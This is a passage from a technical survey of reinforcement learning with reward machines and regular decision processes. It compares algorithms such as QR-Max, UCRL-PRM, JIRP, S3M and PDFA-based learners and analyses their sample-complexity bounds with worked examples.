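Trapasso and colleagues used the threshold of 39 in their experiments, but the theorem requires far more. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, the formula in their appendix gives about 25 million visits to each pair, and the accuracy condition in their main text would require roughly 25 times as many. The experiments therefore test the idea of sharing transitions but do not test the theorem's guarantee.

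### Office experiments

The test problems are grid offices in which the robot sometimes slips sideways. Hitting a decoration ends the episode. Training stopped once a statistical test found no difference between the returns of the learned policy and those of an optimal one. On a map of 12 by 9 cells, the average numbers of training steps over 30 runs were:

| Task | R-Max on the product | QR-Max | R-Max, machine known | QR-Max, machine known |
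|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver coffee | 59,691 | 30,376 | 21,777 | 10,964 |
| deliver coffee and mail | 155,347 | 30,325 | 28,682 | 6,087 |
| visit four places in order | 103,211 | 29,950 | 26,953 | 6,062 |
| visit four places, then deliver both | 287,066 | 38,312 | 30,238 | 4,107 |

The first two columns fit the theory. QR-Max can make at most 108 · 4 · 39 = 16,848 observations of the environment before it has learned it, whatever the task. Its training time therefore hardly changes as the tasks get longer, while that of R-Max grows almost fivefold. The roughly tenfold speedup over R-Max that Trapasso and colleagues describe holds only for the longest tasks. On a 15 by 15 map, QR-Max took 159,597 steps on the last task and R-Max took 1,581,301, whereas for simple deliveries the ratio is often about 2.

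In the last two columns the agent knows the machine, so it can work out what each step would have done in every other machine state and learn from these imagined experiences too. This gives plain R-Max much of the benefit of sharing. Oddly, QR-Max takes fewer steps on longer tasks, and 4,107 steps are too few for 39 visits to each of several hundred pairs. The imagined copies of a step probably count towards the threshold, so with more machine states QR-Max starts using its estimates after fewer real visits. This happened to work here, but copies of one observation contain no new information about how often the robot slips.

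Another task has two coffee machines, the better one worth a reward of 1,000 and the nearer one worth 1. QR-Max learned to fetch the better coffee in about 20,000 steps. QRM, a form of Q-learning for reward machines that builds no model of the environment, needed 9.9 million because it kept returning to the nearer machine.

### Regret with a reward machine

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) bound the agent's regret, which is the difference between T times the highest possible average reward per step and the agent's total undiscounted reward after T steps. The agent sees the base state and the reward machine's state but doesn't know the transition probabilities of either. The reward machine's transitions may be random. In their laundry example, a robot that tries to start a washing machine succeeds with probability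 0.95 if it has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't.

Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, is optimistic like R-Max but expresses its uncertainty through confidence sets. For each base state and action, it considers every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most about

√( (2/n) · (S ln 2 + ln(√(n + 1)/δ′)) )

where n is the number of visits, S the number of base states, and δ′ the error probability allotted to that pair. (The L1 distance adds up the differences between all the probabilities.) It does the same for each machine state and label, with the number of machine states Q in place of S. It then follows the policy with the highest average reward in any model that these sets allow, until the number of observations of some pair has doubled.

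Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard because the two unknown distributions are multiplied together. UCRL-PRM instead multiplies their estimates and allows any joint distribution whose distance from that product is at most the sum of the two radii. This larger set still contains the true model, because two products of distributions never differ by more than the sum of the differences between their factors. A variant of value iteration is enough to find the best policy over this set.

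Sharing data across automaton states can make these sets much smaller. Suppose there are 100 base states, 10 automaton states and 4 actions, δ = 0.05, and the agent has tried an action 1,000 times in one base state, 100 times in each automaton state. With a deterministic machine, the shared estimate has a radius of about 0.41. An algorithm that treats the product as a plain MDP has only 100 visits and 1,000 possible next states for each estimate, which gives a radius of about 3.8. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so this set contains every possible distribution.

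UCRL-PRM has two versions, one with the L1 sets above and one with Bernstein sets, which are tighter when an action has few possible outcomes. UCRL2, a standard algorithm for MDPs, has corresponding versions. D is the diameter of the product, the expected number of steps between its two most distant states under the fastest policy, and E is the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state. The next table omits logarithms and constants, and is for E = 5, a deterministic machine and at most three outcomes per action.

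| Algorithm | Regret grows as | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 on the product, L1 sets | D·S·Q·√(AT) | 2,000·D√T |
| UCRL-PRM, L1 sets | D·√((S²A + Q²E)T) | 201·D√T |
| UCRL2 on the product, Bernstein sets | D·√(3SQAT) | 110·D√T |
| UCRL-PRM, Bernstein sets | D·√((3SA + QE)T) | 35·D√T |

Using the machine's structure thus gains a factor of about 10 with L1 sets but only about 3 (roughly √Q) with Bernstein sets. The general bound for Bernstein sets also has an additive term containing D·Q²S²AE, which is 20 million times D in this example. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret never exceeds T, and the bound is uninformative until T is very large.

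For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues prove a sharper result without this term. It mostly replaces D with a restricted diameter, which compares only machine states that the agent can reach in one step. In their example, Q machine states form a ring. At each step, an event that moves the machine one place in either direction becomes possible with probability 0.1. With 10 machine states, the diameter is about 51 and the restricted diameter is at most about 21. With 100 machine states, the diameter rises to about 501, but the restricted diameter stays the same. A wrong estimate of an environment transition has little effect here because the machine is never more than one place away from where the agent expected it.

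They also prove that for some processes with deterministic reward machines, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times √(D·S·A·T). The known lower bound for MDPs would suggest an additional factor of √Q, but its worst-case MDPs can't arise as products of an environment and a reward machine. In the example with D = 200, the new bound is about 140 times smaller than the upper bound for L1 sets and 25 times smaller than the one for Bernstein sets, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bourel and colleagues think their lower bound is probably loose for random machines.

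### Asking the environment questions

All of this assumes the agent sees the machine state. If it sees only labels and rewards, it has to learn the machine as well.

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L∗ learns an automaton by asking a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks for the output on a particular input sequence. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the teacher gives a counterexample if it is not. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

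For the coffee robot, L∗ asks what each label would earn after various beginnings:

| Labels so far | Reward if C comes next | Reward if G comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| G | 0 | 0 |
| C, C | 0 | 10 |
| C, G | 0 | 0 |

There are only two different rows, so L∗ proposes a machine with two states. The machine is correct, with C leading to the state for the row with a 10 and G leading to the state for the row without one.

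To answer a membership query, the agent must produce the queried sequence of labels by acting in the environment. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Gavin Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it can plan how to do this. They pair each base state with the number of labels already produced, then compute a policy that either maximizes the probability of completing the sequence or minimizes the expected number of steps, including resets. Steps without a label don't interrupt the sequence.

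The coffee robot can answer its queries easily. It waits until C occurs, which takes 5 steps on average, and delivers until G occurs, which takes 2. Six runs cover the whole table and take 59 steps on average, not counting resets. Queries can take far more steps if the robot can't prevent unwanted labels. If base state I also had a label that the machine had to read, each attempt at a query for ten requests in a row would succeed with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. A polynomial number of queries can therefore take an exponential number of steps.

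To replace the equivalence query, Rens and colleagues let the agent follow the best policy for its proposed machine and treat any reward that differs from the machine's prediction as a counterexample. They prove that with probability 1 the agent either finds a counterexample or earns the average reward that the machine predicts. This method alone can leave the agent with a wrong machine. For example, a treasure hunter who wrongly believes that hiring a guide earns nothing may never hire one, and so never discover the error.

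To prevent this, an expert supplies an average reward that should be achievable. Whenever the proposed machine predicts less than this, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. If the expert's value is no higher than the true optimum, the agent eventually proposes a machine that predicts at least that value. But if the expert's value is too high, the agent can learn the correct machine and then search forever for a counterexample that doesn't exist. Rens and colleagues tested the method on three problems and found it effective. Their running example is a treasure hunt in which the agent obtains a map, buys equipment or hires a guide, and then sells the treasure to a jeweller. With a guide, the four rewards are 10, 70, 95 and 180.

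### Learning from rewarded and unrewarded traces

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) drops the assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities. The agent stores traces that ended with the reward and traces that didn't, and a standard program builds a DFA that accepts the rewarded traces and rejects the others. The DFA's state becomes part of the agent's state, and the agent continues to learn with Q-learning or R-Max.

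One of their two ways to construct the DFA is EDSM, a state-merging algorithm. It begins with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of a stored trace, and merges states as long as no rewarded trace ends in the same state as an unrewarded one. For example, if the coffee robot has earned the reward after ⟨C, G⟩ and ⟨C, I, G⟩, EDSM can merge the states after ⟨C⟩ and ⟨C, I⟩. The merged state has a loop for I, so the DFA also accepts ⟨C, I, I, I, G⟩. Heuristics determine the order of the merges, and a wrong early merge can spoil the whole DFA.

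The other way is to use L∗ and have the agent try to produce each trace that the algorithm queries. Gaon and Brafman prove that this version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that the underlying learning algorithm converges and keeps trying every action. They don't prove this for EDSM. The proof assumes that the agent can eventually produce every queried trace, which is false in a grid because some sequences of cells would require the robot to jump. Their program stops after a fixed number of attempts and records the trace as unrewarded. This does no harm when the trace is impossible, but the record may be wrong if the agent failed to produce a possible trace by chance.

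In the main experiment, a robot on a 5 by 5 grid cleans stains and picks fruit, and its moves go sideways 40% of the time. It earns a special reward for picking fruit once all the stains are gone. R-Max with the correct DFA found the optimal policy after about 2 million steps. With EDSM it came close after about 8 million, and with L∗ it made no significant progress in 25 million, because the robot could rarely produce the queried traces. When the reward instead required two moves to the right just before picking a fruit, L∗ led to the optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM remained stuck on a worse one.

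Their R-Max version already shares transitions as QR-Max does. When a new DFA replaces the old one, the agent keeps its estimates of the environment and recomputes only the rewards and the policy. Trapasso and colleagues nevertheless classify this version as learning on the product. They add separate counting from the start and a bound on the number of bad steps.

### Joint inference with a satisfiability solver

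In Zhe Xu and colleagues' algorithm JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), the agent runs Q-learning with its current reward machine and stores any episode whose rewards contradict it. JIRP then uses a satisfiability solver, rather than heuristic merging, to find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode. The solver is a program that searches for truth values that satisfy a set of logical constraints.

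Suppose the coffee robot has stored two episodes, G with reward 0, and C, G with rewards 0 and 10. A machine with one state would have to give G a reward of both 0 and 10, so the constraints have no solution. With two states, the constraints have several solutions. One of these machines stays in "outstanding" after a delivery, so it would reward every later delivery too. An episode C, G, G with a last reward of 0 would rule it out.

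JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the episodes are long enough. Each counterexample permanently excludes the current machine and never excludes the true one, so the solver never returns a machine larger than necessary. With n states, k labels and r possible rewards there are only (nr)ⁿᵏ machines, so the agent revises its machine finitely often. There are 256 machines for the coffee robot but about 10⁶⁵ for 10 states, 5 labels and 2 rewards, so this count gives no useful bound on learning time. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, JIRP quickly found optimal policies for tasks on which ordinary and hierarchical Q-learning often failed. They also developed a version that uses queries, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version reaches an optimal policy faster.

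### Why the guarantees hold only in the limit

None of these three approaches has a finite bound on the experience needed, and without further assumptions no good bound is possible. Suppose each episode consists of ten choices among four buttons, and only one sequence earns a reward. The environment has one base state, and the reward machine has about a dozen states. But failed episodes all earn nothing, so any learner has to guess among 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million sequences and needs about half a million episodes on average.

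If the agent could see the machine state, it would know immediately when it pressed a wrong button. It could then find the sequence one button at a time, with at most three mistakes per position, and would succeed within 31 episodes. The bounds for QR-Max and UCRL-PRM depend on the agent seeing the machine state as much as on the shared transitions.

Gold proved in 1978 that finding an automaton of a given size that fits arbitrary labelled examples is computationally hard. This obstacle remains even when the agent has enough data.

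### Random reward machines

Gaon and Brafman leave random rewards as an open problem, because a reward that sometimes fails to appear may be random or may depend on the past. Stochastic reward machines extend reward machines to allow random rewards, and probabilistic reward machines extend them to allow random transitions.

Membership queries take many more runs when rewards are random. With a deterministic machine, one run that produces the right labels is enough to learn their reward. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one run is not enough for a probabilistic machine, because the same labels can earn different rewards, and proposes an active learning algorithm that repeats its queries. Suppose a customer silently cancels one coffee order in ten, so that the labels C, G earn 10 only with probability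 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

A more basic problem is that the trace may no longer determine the machine state. If a cancellation leaves no sign, the robot can only hold a belief about whether the order still stands, as in a POMDP. Recent work with finite bounds avoids this by letting the agent see the machine state. Bourel and colleagues do so, and note that Xiaofeng Lin and Xuezhou Zhang (2025) also assume that the agent knows the machine's transition probabilities. Trapasso and colleagues keep an adjustable threshold t_Q so that QR-Max could learn a random machine, but they tested only deterministic ones.

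### What Markovian transitions make easier

When transitions are Markovian, the agent can estimate them before it knows anything about the reward machine, and the estimates remain valid when it revises the machine. It can also use them to plan experiments, as Rens and colleagues do to answer membership queries. If the transitions also depended on an unknown automaton, the agent would need that automaton both to decide which observations to average together and to plan the experiments that would reveal it.

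The evidence is also clearer, because JIRP observes an output of the unknown machine at every step, and a single unexpected reward refutes a deterministic hypothesis. Corazza and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the reward is Markovian and a hidden pattern of past events permanently changes the transitions. In their medical example, a patient's symptoms can worsen only before the change and recover spontaneously only after it, but neither is certain to happen in a given episode. Their convergence proof has to assume that the agent knows which events can occur only before or only after the change, and that every wrong hypothesis can lead to an episode in which such events contradict it.

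Without such signs, the agent has to compare frequencies. On the winter road, driving causes damage with probability 0.2 on ice and 0.02 on a wet surface. The probability of ten trips without damage is about 11% on ice and 82% on the wet road, so even ten identical results leave some doubt about whether two histories should share an automaton state.

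## Learning a regular decision process by interaction

An agent learning an RDP must use the same experience both to work out which histories to group together and to estimate what follows them. This can take a very long time even when the automaton is small.

### A combination lock

Suppose a combination lock has two buttons. Like the earlier four-button task, it rewards only one sequence of ten presses and gives no sign of whether a press was right. Eleven automaton states describe the lock. Ten of them record the number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 9, and the other marks an attempt that can no longer succeed.

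Again the agent can only guess among the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, which takes at least 512.5 attempts on average. An eleventh press adds one automaton state and doubles the number of attempts. A lock with 30 presses has 31 automaton states and takes about 537 million attempts. So no learner can have a guarantee that is polynomial in the number of automaton states alone. Letting the polynomial also depend on the number of actions, 1/ε and ln(1/δ) doesn't help, because these need not change as the lock gets longer.

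If a light went out at the first wrong press, the agent would need at most 11 attempts to open the lock. The light would help as much as seeing the machine state did in the four-button task. An agent that pressed buttons at random would still open the lock only once in 1,024 attempts on average. The difficulty therefore depends on what the agent observes and how it explores, and a useful guarantee has to include a measure of both.

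### Choosing from a list of candidates

Some general results avoid the problem by assuming that the agent starts with a class of environments that contains the true one. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Peter Sunehag (2013) studied such agents, allowing the environments to depend on history in any way. The class can be finite or, more generally, compact, which roughly means that finitely many members come close to all the others. The 1,024 possible locks form a finite class, and we should expect the effort there to grow with the size of the class.

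The class of RDPs is too large. With 10 automaton states and 4 input symbols, there are already 10⁴⁰ possible transition functions, before we consider any probabilities. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* points out that the class is not compact without a limit on the number of automaton states, so the 2013 results don't cover it.

Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Rémi Munos and Daniil Ryabko (2011) instead gave the agent a finite set of candidate maps from histories to states and had it select a good one. For the slot machine whose two arms swap their winning probabilities after every win, the candidates might be "the last pull", "the last two pulls" and "whether the number of wins is even". This helps only if the designer has included the right map. Phuong Nguyen and colleagues (2013) allowed infinitely many candidates but didn't fix a way of representing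 them, so their method can't exploit the structure of automata. Earlier algorithms by Hutter and by Joel Veness and colleagues assume a limit on how far back the relevant history goes, but the slot machine has no such limit.

### Clustering histories

According to Corazza and colleagues, the 2019 paper that introduced RDPs only sketched how an agent could learn one from traces. Abadi and Brafman published the first full algorithm, S3M, short for "Sample, Merge, Mealy Machine". It repeats four steps:

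1. Play a number of episodes.
2. For each history and action, record how often each observation followed, and cluster the cases with similar frequencies.
3. Fit a Mealy machine that outputs the right cluster for every history in the data. This step uses EDSM, the state-merging algorithm that other researchers had used for rewards.
4. Pair the base states with the states of this machine, and use the pairs as the state space for the next round.

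To plan with the final machine, S3M uses the tree search UCT.

The second step compares distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Suppose that arm 0 of the slot machine won 19 times out of 20 after one history, 17 times out of 20 after a second, and 5 times out of 20 after a third. The divergence between the first two is about 0.05, and between the first and the third about 1.13. A threshold of 0.2 therefore puts the first two histories in one cluster and the third in another. Histories with too few samples join the closest cluster. S3M tries several thresholds and keeps the model that best explains the data, penalizing models that have many clusters or clusters with many possible outcomes.

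Abadi and Brafman tested two ways of playing the episodes. "Pure exploration" favours actions that the agent has tried less often in the current base state. "Smart sampling" runs Q-learning on the current pairs of base state and machine state, so it already uses what the machine has learned. They compared both with R-Max on the base states alone, in four domains:

- the slot machine, with winning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2
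- a slot machine whose better arm wins with probability 0.8 but pays nothing for one turn after every k pulls
- a slot machine on which both arms win with probability 0.2 until the player enters a secret sequence of pulls, after which every pull wins
- a 4 by 4 maze in which the agent's orientation turns by 90° after every three actions, and one move in ten goes the opposite way

With smart sampling, S3M learned optimal or nearly optimal policies overall. Pure exploration also did reasonably well, except on the machine with the secret sequence, which works like a combination lock. Abadi and Brafman think random play produced too few episodes near the right sequence. R-Max did much worse on the slot machines and somewhat worse in the maze.

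The learned machines had many more states than necessary, so Abadi and Brafman also checked their predictions. After 150,000 steps, the average Euclidean distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next observation was 0.10 or 0.11 on the slot machines and 0.19 in the maze. With two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.10 means that each probability is off by about 0.07. The predictions were accurate enough for good policies, but all four domains are small and each experiment had only five repetitions.

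### Why single histories are not enough

Ronca and De Giacomo show that S3M can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the size of the task. In their example, an agent crosses a corridor with two rows and m columns. Each column has one enemy, which is in the top cell with a certain probability, say 0.7. This probability changes to 0.3 when the agent hits an enemy and changes back at the next hit. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every enemy it avoids. An automaton with 2m states is enough to represent the task, because it only has to track the column and whether the number of hits is even.

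S3M needs several samples of what follows a history, but here long histories almost never recur. Whatever the agent does, two runs have the same result, hit or miss, in a given column with probability at most 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They match on all of 40 columns with probability at most 0.58⁴⁰, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. 10,000 runs form about 50 million pairs, so the chance that any 40-column history occurs twice is below 2%. If none does, each estimate of what comes next rests on one observation and is either 0 or 1. Ronca and De Giacomo conclude that such an estimate makes the worse cell look better with probability at least 0.3. They analyze only the clustering and do not determine whether fitting the Mealy machine could correct some of these errors.

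### Learning a probabilistic automaton

Their own method pools all the histories that lead to the same automaton state. It uses probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs), which generate strings. In each state, a PDFA has a probability for every possible next symbol and for ending the string, and the symbol determines the next state.

An RDP becomes a PDFA once the agent's behaviour is fixed. Suppose that at each step the agent ends the episode with probability p and otherwise picks an action at random. Each episode is then a string whose symbols are triples of an action, an observation and a reward. With p = 1/21, for example, the slot machine in its first state produces "arm 0, win" with probability (20/21) · ½ · 0.9 ≈ 0.43. Learning the RDP then amounts to learning a PDFA from strings, and algorithms for this already existed.

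These algorithms build the automaton outwards from its start state. They keep a set of safe states, which are already identified, and a set of candidate states, each one symbol beyond a safe state. They compare the continuations observed after each candidate with those observed after each safe state. If the candidate's continuations differ from those of every safe state, it becomes a new safe state and its successors become candidates. Otherwise, the algorithms merge it with the safe state it resembles. In the corridor, all runs with an even number of hits at column 20 contribute to the same comparison, even if their histories all differ.

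The complete method, when the agent knows an upper limit n̂ on the number of automaton states, is:

1. Play episodes at random with p = 1/(10n̂ + 1), so that they last 10n̂ steps on average.
2. Learn a PDFA with AdaCT, an algorithm by Borja Balle, Jorge Castro and Ricard Gavaldà.
3. Divide its symbol probabilities by the probability of choosing each action, (1 − p)/|A|, which gives an MDP whose states are the automaton states.
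4. Solve this MDP by value iteration, and use the PDFA's transitions to track the automaton state while following the solution.

If the agent doesn't know an upper limit, it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and collects new data each time.

### What makes an RDP hard to learn

Ronca and De Giacomo describe an RDP by seven parameters. Three of them are the number of actions |A|, the largest reward Rmax and 1/(1 − γ), which reflects how far ahead the agent must look. The other four describe the automaton and how it appears to an agent that acts at random:

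| Parameter | Meaning | Slot machine | Dark lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | number of automaton states | 2 | 11 |
| η, degree of determinism | smallest non-zero probability of any next observation | 0.1 | 1 |
| ρ, reachability | smallest non-zero probability of reaching an automaton state within n steps | 0.80 | 1/512 |
| μ, distinguishability | how far apart the two most similar automaton states are | 0.35 | 1/1,024 |

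The distance between two automaton states is the largest difference in any trace's probability between them. For the slot machine, the trace with the largest difference is a single pull of either arm. "Arm 0, win" has probability 0.45 from one state and 0.10 from the other, a difference of 0.35. In the lock without a light, a fresh start and a failed attempt differ only if the agent now presses all ten correct buttons, which it does with probability 1/1,024.

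The lock is deterministic and has few automaton states, so only ρ and μ reflect its difficulty. With the probabilities above, ρ is at least ½ and μ at least 0.15 in a corridor of any length. Their algorithm therefore needs only polynomially many steps in the corridor, while S3M needs exponentially many.

Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that no algorithm has a polynomial guarantee if we omit any of the seven parameters. The proof for distinguishability assumes that a problem used in cryptography is hard. The agent sees m random bits, then guesses whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and the answer it receives is sometimes wrong. An automaton with about 2m states can track the parity, and random play reaches all of them easily, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset from noisy answers. In the published construction, however, the reward depends on the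 true parity and so reveals it without noise. An agent could then find the subset by solving linear equations. Rewarding the agent for matching the noisy answer instead repairs the proof.

For reachability, they use a chain in which every step has a 50% chance of ending the episode, and the agent has to learn the right action at the far end. If the chain is twenty steps long, only about one episode in a million reaches the end, whatever the agent does. A wrong action there hardly affects the policy's value from the start, and it matters only because Ronca and De Giacomo require the policy to be near-optimal after every history. The lock is a stronger example, since the best policy always reaches the last press and a mistake there loses the whole reward.

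### The bound and its size

For an agent that knows n̂, the number of episodes needed is at most of order

(|A| · n̂ · |Σ| / (ρη)) · ( 1/μ² + n̂² · |Σ|² · |A|² · Rmax² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²) )

leaving out logarithms. |Σ| is the number of possible symbols, at most n · |A| · ⌈1/η⌉. The theorem gives this expression as a number of action steps, but the proof derives it for episodes, which last 10n̂ steps on average. The number of steps is therefore larger by that factor.

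The proof works backwards from the policy to the data. Take the slot machine with a reward of 1 for each win, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n̂ = 2:

1. A policy that is ε-optimal for the MDP built from the true automaton is also ε-optimal for the RDP, because the automaton state determines everything that follows.
2. It is enough to solve an approximate MDP if each of its distributions is within ε′ = (1 − γ)³ε/(3Rmax) of the true one. Here this is about 0.00017.
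3. To achieve this, each symbol probability in the PDFA must be within ε″ = (1 − p)ε′/(|A| · n · |Σ|) of the true one, or about 0.00001.
4. Random stopping does little harm. The chance of playing on for n steps is at least 0.9, so ρ and μ fall by at most 10%.
5. The known guarantee for AdaCT then gives the number of episodes. The term with μ comes from telling automaton states apart, and the term with ε from estimating their probabilities.

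With the constants and logarithms from the appendix, the first term requires about 3.2 million episodes and the second about 23 trillion. At 20 steps per episode, that is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ pulls for a slot machine with two automaton states. Nearly all of these pulls are needed for the extreme accuracy that the proof requires of every probability, and very few are needed to discover the memory.

An agent that doesn't know n̂ has a much weaker guarantee. Round ℓ of the search takes about ℓ⁴ steps, so the total after ℓ rounds is about ℓ⁵, and the bound on the number of steps becomes

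n⁵ + (|Σ|⁵ · |A|⁵ / (ρ⁵η⁵)) · ( 1/μ¹⁰ + n¹⁰ · |Σ|¹⁰ · |A|¹⁰ · Rmax¹⁰ / (ε¹⁰ · (1 − γ)³⁰) )

For the same slot machine, the bound is about 10⁵⁵, even without constants and logarithms. S3M, which has no guarantee, found a good policy for this machine in Abadi and Brafman's much shorter experiments. The bound therefore does not usefully predict how much data an agent needs. It is still useful because it shows that the requirement grows polynomially in these parameters, so a long corridor is not exponentially harder than a short one.

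### Using the automaton while learning it

Most random exploration is wasted in a lock with a light. In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca and De Giacomo, now with Gabriel Paludo Licks, let the agent use the part of the automaton it has already learned. While the history leads to a safe state, R-Max chooses the actions, treating safe states as states of an ordinary MDP. Once the agent reaches a candidate, it acts at random until the episode ends. The PDFA learner then receives the episode and may add or merge a state.

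R-Max either finds a near-optimal policy within the safe states or leads the agent to a candidate after a limited number of episodes. After enough visits, the PDFA learner can promote or merge the candidate, and the automaton is complete after a limited number of promotions and merges. If the episodes needed to reach a candidate, the visits needed to decide on it, and the number of such decisions all have polynomial bounds, then so does the total number of episodes. The agent no longer has to reach distant states by luck, but it still has to tell them apart. This method therefore doesn't help on the lock without a light, where every unsuccessful attempt looks the same.

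The paper calls the learned map from histories to states a Markov abstraction, which it defines as a map to finitely many states such that two histories with the same state have the same probabilities for the next observation and reward. Strictly, this definition is too weak. On the winter road, for example, a map that merges the states "just rained" and "wet" can satisfy it, yet the resulting process is not an MDP, because frost affects the two states differently. The definition must also require that two histories with the same state still share a state after the same action, observation and reward. Any map computed by an automaton meets this requirement, so the algorithm is unaffected.

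The experiments compared this agent with random exploration and with R-Max run on the observations alone. Each result is an average over five training runs. The clearest advantage over random exploration appeared on a slot machine that moves to its next setting after a win and returns to the first after a loss. Random pulls rarely produce a long enough winning streak to reach the later settings. The agent also learned to cross corridors of up to 64 columns. On an 8 by 8 grid where it couldn't see its position at 20% of the steps, it behaved optimally after about 500,000 episodes.

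On the four domains from the S3M experiments, however, it learned slowly. It didn't converge in two versions of the rotating maze, or on the malfunctioning slot machine when the better arm fails after every five pulls. Compared with the published results for S3M, it did better on the original slot machine and worse on the malfunctioning one and in the maze. The paper attributes this to low distinguishability. A calculation for the malfunctioning machine, using the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 from the S3M experiments and ignoring the time limit, supports this explanation. A machine that has just recovered behaves identically to one whose better arm has been pulled once since recovery, until the second machine fails. The clearest difference is a run of five wins on the better arm, which has probability (½ · 0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.01 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the arm fails after every two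 pulls, the difference is 0.16. Since the number of samples needed to tell two states apart grows as 1/μ², going from two pulls to five multiplies that number by about 240.

Another comparison was with a 2019 method by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, which uses local search to learn reward machines for partially observable tasks. Neither method converged on the other's test problems. Distinguishability thus describes a weakness of PDFA learners, and other methods fail for different reasons.

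### When the agent can see the automaton state

In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) gave a learner the current states of all the automata, so it didn't have to learn the memory. The learner was not given the transition probabilities or the rewards. It estimated the value of each action from the returns of complete episodes, a technique called Monte Carlo learning.

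In one experiment, the agent had to walk along a grid of 5 by 2 cells, and every move succeeded with probability 0.8. In a second version, moving east from the third cell succeeded with probability only 0.1 if the agent had just come from the second cell. This change added only one state to the expanded MDP, but the agent learned much less well over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes.

The second version is only slightly harder for an agent that knows the model. As the formula is written, the obstacle affects only the first attempt, because after a failed move the agent's previous cell is the third cell. The average number of steps needed to leave that cell therefore rises from 1.25 to about 2.1. The learner may partly explain the difference, because the published algorithm replaces the old estimate with each new return instead of averaging the two, which makes the estimates unreliable when outcomes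 are random.

Longer tasks were also hard, even though the agent could observe the automaton state. When the robot had to visit several cells in order, the share of nearly optimal results dropped sharply between 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids and reached zero at 7 by 7. Shaping the rewards by the distance to an accepting automaton state considerably reduced this decline. An agent that rarely completes the task by chance therefore needs more than the automaton state to learn it.

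### Evidence from a single observation

Corazza and colleagues make the automaton easier to identify by using markers, which are events known to occur only before or only after the permanent switch in the transition probabilities. A single marker shows whether a history falls before or after the switch, whereas S3M must compare frequencies to determine whether two histories differ.

Their algorithm, TCIRL, starts with a DFA that never reports a switch and runs Q-learning on pairs of a base state and a DFA state. If a marker contradicts the DFA, TCIRL stores the episode and, as in JIRP, uses a satisfiability solver to find a new smallest DFA. In TCIRL, this DFA must agree with all stored markers and never switch back. Q-learning then continues with the new DFA, and each new DFA state starts with the values of the old state it most often corresponds to.

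In the medical example, the agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine. The switch, after which the patient's symptoms tend to improve, comes once the agent has visited three of the sites in the order 1, 2, 1, 4, with any other visits in between. A second example is a road with three traffic lights, where a certain rhythm of changing the lights attracts more traffic and the agent has to avoid it. Each method trained for 500,000 steps in each of 50 runs, with these average returns at the end:

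| Method | Medical task | Traffic task |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| deep Q-network that sees the last four steps | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without memory | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| deep Q-network that sees only the current step | 10.6 | 29.3 |

On average, TCIRL's returns were within 0.1 of those of a Q-learner that saw the true automaton's state from the start. In the medical task, all 50 runs found the correct five-state DFA. In the traffic task, they all found seven-state DFAs that were correct for every history before an episode ends. TCIRL revised its DFA an average of only 2.2 times per run in the medical task and 4.6 times in the traffic task.

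These tasks are far from being locks. Q-learning without memory completed the gene sequence in 42% of its final test episodes, and the markers occur often. The convergence proof doesn't require frequent markers, but it guarantees success only in the limit.

Corazza and colleagues bound how long an episode must be to expose a wrong DFA. Each step of the shortest such episode has a base state, a state of the true automaton and a state of the wrong DFA. No combination of the three can occur twice, because cutting out the steps in between would give a shorter episode that still exposes the error. The length is therefore at most |S| · n², where n is the number of states of the smallest correct DFA. The medical task has about 2,500 base states and n = 5, so the bound is about 62,500 steps, although episodes of 100 steps were enough in the experiments.

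A short episode can still be rare. If the switch required the ten correct presses of the combination lock, an eleven-step episode could reveal it, but an agent pressing at random would make those presses in at most one episode in 1,024.

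## Learning a regular decision process from a fixed dataset

Unlike the learners described so far, an offline learner can't choose what to try next. It receives a fixed set of episodes, all produced by one behaviour policy, and has to find a good policy without further interaction. For example, someone may have a hospital's treatment records but not be allowed to experiment on patients. The learner still has to discover the automaton, but only from histories that the behaviour policy produced.

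### RegORL

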